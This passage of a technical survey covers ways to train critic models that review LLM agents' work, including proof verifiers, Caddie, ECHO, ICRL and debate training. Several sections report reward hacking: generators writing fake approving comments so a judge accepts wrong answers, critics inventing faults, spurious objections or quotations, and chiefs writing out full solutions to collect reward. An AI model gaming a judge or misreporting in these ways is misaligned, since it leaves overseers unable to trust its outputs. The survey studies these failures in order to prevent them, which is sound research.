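The chief earns 1 if its mark matches exactly, 0.5 if the mark is one level off, and 0 if the chief confuses a perfect proof with a worthless one. It also earns 0 if it leaves out the summary or the mark.

#### The right mark for an invented reason

This reward depends on the mark but not on the faults. Suppose the problem is to prove that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 6 for every whole number *n*. A proof factorises the expression as (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1), shows that at least one of these three consecutive numbers is even, and concludes that the product is divisible by 6. It doesn't show that one of them is divisible by 3, so a mathematician gives it 0.5.

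A chief that gave a mark of 0.5 but objected to the factorisation, which is correct, would still earn the full reward. A proof writer that followed this critique would rewrite a sound step and leave the real gap unfixed. CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs, and a reward based only on marks does nothing to discourage such false reports.

#### Checking the chief's claims

Shao and colleagues closed this gap with a second model, the meta-verifier, which reviews the chief's reviews. Mathematicians rated the quality of the chief's reviews, and the second model learned to predict their ratings. It gives 0 if all the claimed faults are invented and 0.5 if only some are real. A review with no invented faults gets 1, or 0.5 if it is badly worded or its mark doesn't fit the faults it describes. The rating multiplies the chief's reward:

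$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

For the divisibility proof, the rewards work out as follows.

| What the chief reports | Its mark | Reward for the mark | Rating of the faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility by 3 is missing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The factorisation is wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

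The last row shows a limit of the method. The second model checks only the faults that the chief claims. Its instructions are to accept a review that finds no faults, even when the proof contains obvious errors, so only the reward for the mark discourages the chief from missing faults. If a proof has two faults and the chief describes only one, the chief may lose no reward.

On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the chief's reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the second model produced those ratings and had also supplied the reward, so some of the rise may come from the chief learning what this model accepts. Ratings by mathematicians would have been better evidence.

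*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the chief's reasons with an expert's notes on the same proof. A wrong verdict earns 0, while a right verdict earns 1 if the reasons match the notes closely, 0.75 for a basic match and 0.5 for a poor one. This can penalise a chief for missing the fault that the expert found, but only by half the reward if its verdict is right. The method also requires expert notes on every training proof.

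#### Using the chief to train the proof writer

The proof writer starts as a copy of the chief and learns by reinforcement learning, with the chief's mark as its reward. Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote a proof and reviewed it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the chief could easily find errors. They therefore made the writer add a review of its own proof and rewarded both parts:

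$$R = 0.76\,R_Y + 0.24\,R_Z$$

*R<sub>Y</sub>* is the chief's mark for the proof. *R<sub>Z</sub>* is the reward for the writer's self-review, calculated from the mark it gives and the faults it claims, in the same way as the chief's own reward. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer calls it perfect but 0.24 if they describe its faults accurately. A proof with a minor gap earns 0.50 if the writer calls it perfect and 0.62 if they admit the gap. Only a correct proof with an accurate review earns 1, so the writer does best by finding and fixing errors before answering.

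As the writer improved, its remaining errors became harder to find, and the chief needed harder examples. To label a new proof, the chief reviewed it many times and the second model checked each reported fault several times. If the second model confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it confirmed no reported fault, the proof received 1. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

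Experts then marked the finished model's proofs for three competitions.

| Competition | Solved completely | Points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two are gold-medal scores, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. These scores took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not train a proof writer without the second model, so the results show that the whole system works, but not how much the checks on the chief's claims contributed.

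### Rewarding the agent's later success

A chief can mark work accurately and still give advice that an agent can't use. One way to train it to give useful advice is to have an agent revise its work using the critique, then reward the chief if the revision succeeds. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for programming with a method called CTRL, which runs the revised code to check whether it works.

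*Critique-RL* found that this reward can make the chief too timid or too aggressive. In early tests on school mathematics, the chief was rewarded whenever the agent's second answer was right. It became timid, learning to leave right answers alone but getting little better at correcting wrong ones. The researchers then changed the reward to 1 for a corrected answer and 0.2 for a right answer left intact. The chief corrected more answers but still led the agent to change right answers to wrong ones. Under each reward, it got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

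The remedy was to train the chief in two stages. In the first, it earns rewards only for correct verdicts. In the second, it earns 1 if the agent's revision is right, plus 0.2 if the chief's verdict was right. With Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and chief, accuracy on a standard set of competition problems was 45.7% without a chief, 53.9% with a chief trained by CTRL, and 58.4% with the two-stage chief. The chief's verdicts were correct 71.4% of the time with CTRL and 85.2% with two-stage training. In tests with a smaller model, skipping the first stage lowered accuracy by only one point, perhaps because the second stage still rewards correct verdicts to some extent.

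#### Comparing critiques from the same point in a task

Caddie, the method in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, uses no reward for verdicts at all, because partway through a task it is often unclear whether a single step was right or wrong. A search that finds nothing, for example, may still have been worth trying. The training repeats these steps:

1. The agent works on a task until a randomly chosen step.
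2. The chief reads everything so far and writes 16 different critiques.
3. The software makes 16 copies of the task at that point and adds one critique to each.
4. The agent finishes every copy. A critique earns 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.
5. The algorithm makes the chief more likely to write the critiques that did better than the group's average.

If *R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of critique *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, the algorithm uses

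$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds after 4 of the 16 critiques. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the four successful critiques each get +1.73 and the other twelve get −0.58. As in GRPO, a group in which all 16 succeed or all 16 fail provides no training signal, so the algorithm discards it.

All critiques in a group address the same half-finished task, so none gets credit just because the question was easy. But bad advice can still get credit if the agent happens to succeed despite it. The researchers tried finishing each copy five times and averaging the results, which made training steadier but took more compute and gave similar final performance.

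The formula also compares critiques only with each other. If all 16 made the agent less likely to succeed, the least harmful ones would still tend to get positive values. The researchers tried measuring each critique against the agent's success rate with no advice. That version improved quickly but later fell behind. However, they tested it on only 20 tasks in a single run, which is too little to establish which method is better.

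#### What Caddie achieved

The chief and the agent were both Qwen3-4B. In the tests, the agent could ask for advice up to three times per task. MuSiQue questions require combining two to four facts, which the agent finds either in 20 supplied passages or by searching Wikipedia. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Chief | MuSiQue, supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
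|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 23.3 | 16.1 | 20.2 |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.1 | 19.2 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with Caddie | 46.9 | 21.1 | 49.7 |

The trained chief clearly beat Kimi K3, a much larger model, on two of the three tests. On the Wikipedia version, the models were too close to separate. The trained and prompted Qwen3-4B chiefs started from the same weights, so the difference between them is due to training.

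Because Caddie leaves the agent's weights fixed, these gains last only while the chief is available. For the supplied-passages task, the researchers also trained the agent directly, which raised its success rate without a chief from 21.6% to 49.7%, slightly better than the untrained agent did with a chief. Training a new chief for the improved agent raised success again, to 63.6%. Developers who can train the agent may therefore want to train both the agent and a chief, but those who use a model through another company's servers can usually train only the chief.

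#### Other agents and other tasks

The chief trained with Qwen3-4B also helped agents it had never worked with. These are success rates in percent on MuSiQue with supplied passages.

| Agent | No chief | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

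Prompted chiefs made the two stronger agents worse. Kimi K3 scored 8.4 points lower when a second copy of itself gave advice, but 12.4 points higher when the small trained chief did. With Wikipedia searches, Caddie improved these agents by only 0.8 to 6.2 points.

The researchers also tested MuSiQue-trained chiefs on a web-search benchmark and on customer service for a simulated shop and airline. The chief trained on Wikipedia searches raised the average success of both agents on all three tasks. The chief trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's success at web search from 48.8% to 44.5%. A prompted Kimi K3 chief gave Qwen3.8-27B its best results at the shop but lowered its success at the airline from 74.4% to 62.5%. But the airline had only 20 tasks, and the published margins of error do not account for the choice of tasks.

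In one shop task, a customer returned a damaged bicycle and wanted the refund on the card used for the order. The agent had already found the right card, a Mastercard, but the prompted Qwen3-4B acting as chief told it to send the refund to a Visa card. The agent did so, the shop's system rejected the return, and a human had to take over. With the trained chief, the agent sent the refund to the Mastercard.

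Asawa and colleagues had earlier trained chiefs on the agent's results, without branching from the middle of a task. Their tax chief, trained with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, raised the accuracy of the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. They estimate that training with a cheap agent and then advising an expensive one saved them thousands of dollars.

### When the chief solves the task itself

A chief rewarded for the agent's success can earn that reward without giving useful criticism. After a few hundred training steps on mathematics problems, Caddie's chief began to write complete solutions that the agent could simply follow.

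If the chief is rewarded when the agent solves a problem, it can get a higher reward by writing out the solution than by giving a hint. Suppose a good hint lets the agent solve a problem 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6. If the chief can write a correct solution and the agent always copies it, the reward is 1, the highest possible. Training therefore keeps strengthening the chief's ability to solve problems, while the agent only has to copy. Such a chief may be no use to an agent working on problems that the chief cannot solve, and an agent that copies answers does not practise solving problems itself.

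This is less of a problem in tasks with many steps, because the chief cannot write down the result of a search that the agent hasn't made yet, but it can still happen. In a published example from the web-search benchmark, the trained chief told the agent to return a specific paper title as its final answer, though the agent had already found that title.

Gandhi and colleagues measured how much a programming agent copies from its chief. The agent, Qwen3-32B, fixed 40.6% of the bugs when Claude Opus 4.6, a strong Anthropic model, gave it detailed advice, and 26.8% when the advice was general. In a sample of 50 tasks, 23 submissions under detailed advice took over 30% of their lines straight from the chief, compared with one under general advice. So detailed advice works if the chief is a better programmer than the agent.

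Because their own chiefs were much smaller than most of the agents, the researchers trained them to give direction without writing code. A chief first learned by imitating general critiques from Claude Opus 4.6. After this stage, only 29% of its critiques were both correct and specific, compared with 67% of Claude's, and most of the others were correct but vague. It then wrote ten critiques at a time, and a judge picked the best and the worst. The researchers trained the chief on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred of two texts more likely relative to the other.

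With the best trained chief, six agents each solved 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points more of 500 real software problems. The published figures use the better of two advice schedules for each agent, so they slightly overstate the gains. Training the chief this way requires no branching or known outcomes, but it requires a strong model to imitate, and the chief may copy that model's mistakes.

### Rewarding advice that the agent follows

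Caddie does not show whether a trained chief is also a better teacher, because its agent never learns. Kim and colleagues tested this on writing tasks, which have no answer key. They were concerned that a chief might get credit for an improvement it didn't cause, since an agent can ignore a critique and still write a better second draft. Their reward comes from a judge that sees the task, both drafts and the critique together. The judge assesses whether the fault named in the critique is real, whether the agent followed the advice, and whether the criticised part improved, then gives one score from 1 to 10.

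The experiment compared three chiefs, trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards, with a prompted 120-billion-parameter model. The first column below scores the agent's second draft, written with a critique in view. The second column scores the agent working without a chief, after DPO training to prefer improved second drafts to its first drafts. Scores are out of 100.

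| Source of the critique | Second draft | Agent after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft, or untrained agent) | 72.3 | 72.3 |
| None (second attempt) | 73.3 | not tested |
| A critique of some other draft | 72.9 | not tested |
| Prompted 120B model | 73.8 | 75.4 |
| 8B, rewarded for critiques that read well | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| 8B, rewarded for better second drafts | 74.4 | 75.6 |
| 8B, rewarded for real faults, followed and fixed | 75.1 | 76.0 |

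The combined reward worked best in both columns. Critiques attached to the wrong drafts were no better than a plain second attempt, so the content of the advice mattered. The combined reward's advantage over the prompted model shrank from 1.3 points to 0.6 once the agent had been trained, and a chief with no special training could provide most of the training gain. One likely reason for the smaller gap is that a separate judge had removed the second drafts that were no better than the first, so the agent never learned from the worst results of bad advice.

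Human readers saw a bigger difference. Three students compared the trained agents' answers to 50 prompts. They preferred the answers from the combined reward in 35 cases and those from the prompted 120B chief in 7.

### Training the chief and the agent together

If the agent keeps learning, a chief that helped it at first may stop being useful. An agent that is new to online shopping may need to be told to read the product page before buying. Once it does this every time, that advice is redundant, and its remaining failures may come from overlooking one requirement in a long request.

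The two-stage experiment with Caddie gives some evidence of this. The chief trained with the original agent raised the directly trained agent's success on supplied passages by 2.0 points, while one trained with the improved agent raised it by 13.9. On Wikipedia searches, though, the older chief did at least as well, raising success by 4.8 points compared with 3.7 for the newer one.

ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, updates the chief and the agent at the same time. The agent attempts a task and an outside scorer gives the attempt a score *s<sub>o</sub>* between 0 and 1. The chief reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The agent makes a new attempt with each critique, which earns a score *s<sub>r</sub>*. Reinforcement learning then makes the agent more likely to repeat its better attempts and the chief more likely to write the critiques that led to them. The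 chief's reward is

$$r_c = \ln\left(\frac{1 - s_o + 0.1}{1 - s_r + 0.1}\right)$$

An improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 earns 0.11, and one from 0.9 to 1.0 earns 0.69. This is meant to keep the chief looking for small faults in work that is already good. All eight critiques respond to the same attempt, so the starting score cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and the formula only adds weight to differences between high final scores. It makes no difference on tasks that can only be passed or failed, and the researchers tested its effect only on the two benchmarks with partial credit. Replacing it with the plain difference in scores lowered performance on those benchmarks by 2.0 to 4.3 points.

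The next table compares ECHO with GRPO, which trains the agent on scores alone, and with a version of ECHO whose chief never changes. SciWorld consists of simulated science experiments, and DeepSearch consists of questions that need repeated searches.

| Agent and method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed chief | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
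| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 83.6 | 89.5 | 81.2 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed chief | 85.0 | 92.5 | 72.2 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 90.0 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 46.8 |

ECHO beat GRPO in all eight comparisons, by an average of 7.3 points for the smaller agent and 4.9 for the larger, but took about 15% longer to train. With a fixed chief, both agents scored about 10 points lower on SciWorld than with no chief, so bad critiques can harm an agent during training as well as in use.

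The researchers blame the fixed chief's results on its becoming outdated. But they appear to have frozen it before training began, so the comparison combines the harm from an untrained chief with the harm from an outdated one. Developers could separate the two by training the chief for the first part of the run and then freezing it.

Other measurements do show the chief adapting. On WebShop, a separate model classified 62% of the chief's critiques as general guidance early in training and 9% late. The share it classified as identifying a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. Late in training, retrying with a critique raised the WebShop score by 7.5 points, compared with 0.2 points for retrying without one.

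The paper does not say whether the agents received critiques in the final tests. ECHO rewards only attempts made when the agents can see a critique, so they may do worse without one.

Kim and colleagues also trained both models in three alternating rounds. The agent scored 76.7, compared with 76.0 when they trained each model only once on the same amount of data. The students preferred its answers in 36 of 50 cases and the once-trained agent's in 5. Some of this improvement may have come from training the agent on fresher examples of its own writing, rather than from keeping the chief up to date.

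A chief seems to work best with the agent it trained with. When Kim and colleagues taught the 8-billion-parameter agent with chiefs trained for two smaller agents, its score rose by 2.3 and 2.8 points, compared with 3.6 with its own chief. A developer could therefore reuse an existing chief for a new agent and keep much of the benefit, then retrain the chief if the agent stops improving.

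## Choosing between a chief, self-critique and debate

A separate chief costs money to run and often needs training, so developers should consider whether self-critique or debate would do the same job. In self-critique, the agent's own model reviews its work. In debate, a critic argues about an answer in front of a judge, and the judge's verdict becomes the agent's reward. Because the critic writes for the judge, whereas a chief writes for the agent, debate trains the agent only through a numerical reward. Debate is mainly useful for making that reward trustworthy when nobody knows the right answers.

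### Self-critique

#### Early failures

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent after up to two reviews, with and without the correct answers being used this way.

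| Model and task | First answer | Reviews stop once the answer is right | No outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell whether their own answers were right. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, with wrong options that seemed relevant. Asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer often led it to switch to one of these.

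They also found that some earlier studies had put requirements in the review prompt that were missing from the first prompt. When the first prompt for a constrained writing task included the requirements, the first answer scored 81.8, and a review then lowered the score to 75.1.

#### What newer models can do

Models from 2025 and 2026 do better, mainly on work that is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check by going through the formula. The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from two difficult benchmarks, for two of the models. Figures are percentages of questions.

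| Task and model | Right before | Repaired | Corrupted | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Logical formulas, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 |
| BBEH (reasoning), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| BBEH (reasoning), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 47.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
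| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

On the formulas, reviewing removed about two thirds of the models' errors on average and almost never made a right answer wrong. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The gain from a review on BBEH was larger for question types that other language models had rated as easier to verify (correlation 0.65).

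Stav and colleagues did not compare their method with taking a vote among several independent answers, using the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues had argued that tests of self-correction need this comparison. Without it, part of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

Reasoning models also correct themselves before they finish a first answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open models and found that the models often corrected them within the same response. This may explain why the strongest model in Stav and colleagues' tests gained little from a separate review on the two question sets. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also reports that small models become less accurate once self-correction goes beyond a certain length.

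A model judges its own work better when it can compare several attempts. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models generate 8 or 16 solutions to each programming or mathematics problem and choose the best. When the model scored each solution alone, it often gave high marks to plausible but wrong ones. When it compared solutions two at a time in a kind of tournament, the chosen solution was right up to 10% more often. This method needs several attempts at every task, which takes a lot of computation when agent tasks are long.

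#### Training a model to absorb its own critiques

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ICRL*, use self-critique in training, so that the agent improves without needing a review later. One model plays both the agent (the "solver") and the chief (the "critic"), under different prompts. Training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the environment reports whether it succeeded.
2. If it failed, the same model reads the attempt as chief and writes a critique.
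3. The agent tries again with the critique in view.
4. The chief earns 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise it earns the improvement in the agent's score, which can be above zero only on tasks with partial credit.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. It compares the agent's attempts only with other attempts, and critiques only with other critiques, because their rewards measure different things.

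As in Critique-GRPO, the training removes the critique from the prompt and makes the successful retry more likely as a first answer. The difficulty is that parts of the retry may make sense only with the critique in view. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply the update for each token by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t})}$$

Here *x* is the task, *c* the critique and *y<sub>t</sub>* the next token of the retry. If the model would write a token with probability 0.6 with the critique and 0.3 without it, the weight is 0.5. Suppose a critique mentions a customer's delivery date and the retry repeats it. Without the critique, the agent would almost never write that date, so the weight is close to zero and the agent hardly learns to invent it. An upper limit stops any weight from becoming very large.

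Zhang and colleagues did nearly the opposite in Critique-GRPO, concentrating training on the steps the agent was least likely to write unaided. The agent learns more from each retry this way, but some of what it learns may depend on the critique. Lin and colleagues compared the two methods, with Critique-GRPO also using self-critique. The agent tasks were household chores, online shopping and four sets of search questions. The figures are average scores without a critique at test time.

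| Training method | Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critiques | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| Critique-GRPO with self-critique | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

ICRL scored 7.8 and 5.0 points higher than GRPO on agent tasks and 7.0 points higher in mathematics. Critique-GRPO, which also uses self-critique, was only 1 to 2 points behind ICRL, so most of this gain comes from using self-critique at all. When Lin and colleagues removed the weights from ICRL, its average score over all tasks fell from 69.8 to 67.8.

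These results are consistent with the failures of 2023. In ICRL, the environment signals which attempts failed, so the model only has to explain a known failure, not judge whether its work is right. Developers without an outside check could not run the method in this form.

Lin and colleagues also kept the trained 8B agent fixed and varied the chief that helped it revise. On household tasks, the agent's success rate was 90.5% without revision, 95.0% with its own critiques and 94.5% with critiques from Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large. In the online shop, the corresponding rates were 76.0%, 78.5% and 80.0%. The agent's own critiques averaged 57 tokens on household tasks, compared with 527 for Qwen3-32B's. So a model can be about as good a chief for itself as a larger model not trained as a chief.

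### Is a second model necessary?

A chief could do better than self-critique because it is a different model and makes different mistakes, because it has more information, or because developers trained it to review. Only the first advantage requires a second model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) directly compares review by a second model with review by the agent's own model. It scores reviewers with F1, which combines the share of real problems a reviewer finds with the share of its reported problems that are real. The best second model scored 32.3%. The agent's model scored 28.6% when it reviewed the work in a fresh context and 27.1% in an ordinary self-review. The gap between 32.3% and 28.6% was not statistically significant, though the experiment was not designed to show that the two are equal. The choice of second model made a bigger difference, since a lightweight one scored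 24.0%.

Training experiments give similar results. Zeng and colleagues improved Gemma 4 31B with critiques that the model itself wrote while it had access to privileged information. Kimi K3 did worse with advice from an untrained copy of itself but better with advice from a much smaller trained chief. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check programs was a better reviewer than a copy trained both to write and to check them. Small models may not have the capacity to do both jobs well.

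Self-review can be too lenient when a model does it in the same conversation as the work. DeepSeek's proof writer overrated its proofs when it reviewed them in the same response, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found similar leniency in ten models that rated their own code and actions within the same conversation. Using a fresh conversation for the review largely avoids this. Developers should also leave out labels saying who wrote the work, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can push scores up or down.

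*VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model can find its own errors. A reviewer can concentrate on one claim at a time and look up evidence for it. It can compare several attempts and investigate where they differ. It can also work from a list of checks based on past failures, which may reveal a requirement missing from every attempt. Developers can provide all of this without a second model.

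### Debate

Some researchers use "debate" for a discussion in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues found this a poor use of computation. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that discussed school mathematics problems for two rounds reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. The debates described here are instead meant to help a judge decide whether an answer deserves a reward.

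#### Training with a debate

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of debate as a training method. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in the AIME competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights frozen. The judge was slightly better at solving the problems at first, but the trained model soon overtook it. The team chose this setup to imitate a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a more capable new one.

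The trained model played two roles under different prompts. As generator, it wrote a solution with a final answer. As critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique for the judge. Both had private reasoning that neither the other player nor the judge could see. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If *r* is the share of votes that accept the answer, the rewards are

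$$R_{\text{generator}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r$$

If six of the eight votes are for accepting the answer, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The critic therefore gains whenever the judge rejects an answer, even if the answer is correct.

Kenton and colleagues compared this with two simpler rewards. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique, and in the other, software compared the final answer with the true one. The researchers did not use the true answers in the debate training, but they did use them to measure what was happening.

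| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using true answers, a gain of 2 points. More importantly, accuracy with debate stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it declined while the reward kept rising. Developers who have no true answers cannot see when accuracy peaks, so they need a method that stays accurate even if they train past that point.

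#### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

To detect reward hacking, the researchers tracked the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well its verdicts match the truth. It is calculated from the numbers of four kinds of verdict:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TN \times TP - FN \times FP}{\sqrt{N_{\text{accepted}} \times N_{\text{rejected}} \times N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}}}}$$

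*TP* counts right answers that the judge accepts, *TN* wrong answers that it rejects, *FP* wrong answers that it accepts and *FN* right answers that it rejects. The factors under the square root are the totals of accepted, rejected, right and wrong answers. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. In this invented example, an agent answers 100 problems early in training and 100 late, and gets 70 right each time.

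| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (*TP*) | 63 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted (*FP*) | 6 | 24 |
| Right answers rejected (*FN*) | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong answers rejected (*TN*) | 24 | 6 |
| Share accepted, or average reward | 69% | 93% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The agent is no better at mathematics, but its average reward has risen by 24 points because it has become better at getting wrong answers accepted. The judge's accuracy has fallen from 87% to 75%, and a judge that accepted every answer would score 70%. The MCC shows more clearly that the judge has lost most of its ability to recognise wrong answers.

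In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate. Without a critic, the generator learned to add comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic, and it did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to imitate the judge, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

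#### What the critic learned

In early trials without a word limit, the critic came to write much longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They cite concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made the generator more accurate, but the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections.

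Instructions had little effect compared with the reward. One version of the prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm right answers. The critic often did so early in training but rarely later, because confirming an answer earned no reward. Training also overrode a harmful instruction. When a prompt told the generator to give wrong answers, accuracy still recovered to about the same peak as without the prompt.

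The critic also had to learn alongside the generator. In preliminary trials, a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone. This suggests that adding a chief that is prompted but not trained to a judge may not prevent reward hacking.

The team also tested longer debates, in which the generator replied to the critique before the judge voted. The reply did not help the normal judge, but it did help one that the researchers had weakened by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. With the reply, training under this weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy of the ordinary debate. But the arguments became less honest, and the critic often made up quotations from the solution.

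#### How strong the evidence is

The researchers ran the judge-only training three times, the debate training four times with different settings, and the training on true answers once. They report a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but call this overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, to keep the two roles stable, and used only half of each batch to train the generator. Some of the delay in reward hacking could come from this slower learning. A judge-only run at the lower rate would have tested this.

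All the problems had a definite final answer. A judge may find it harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one when correctness is a matter of opinion.

The team tried two alternatives that needed fewer resources: having the judge choose the better of two solutions, and having the generator write its solution in short numbered steps. Both led to worse reward hacking than using the judge alone. The failure of paired comparison is surprising given Singh and colleagues' results. The results may differ because their model chose among ordinary solutions, whereas this judge assessed solutions from a generator being trained to win its approval.

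#### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

Elasky and colleagues' experiment helps to predict when a critic will be useful, although it involved no training. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule behind a set of coloured grids. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the judge saw only the stronger model's case for its answer. In a debate, the stronger model also acted as critic. This critic could agree with the answer, unlike the critic in Kenton and colleagues' training, which was rewarded only for rejecting answers.

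The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 changed when the critic joined. Macro-F1 averages the judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The last two columns come from a review of the transcripts and show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
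|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are small enough to be due to chance. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

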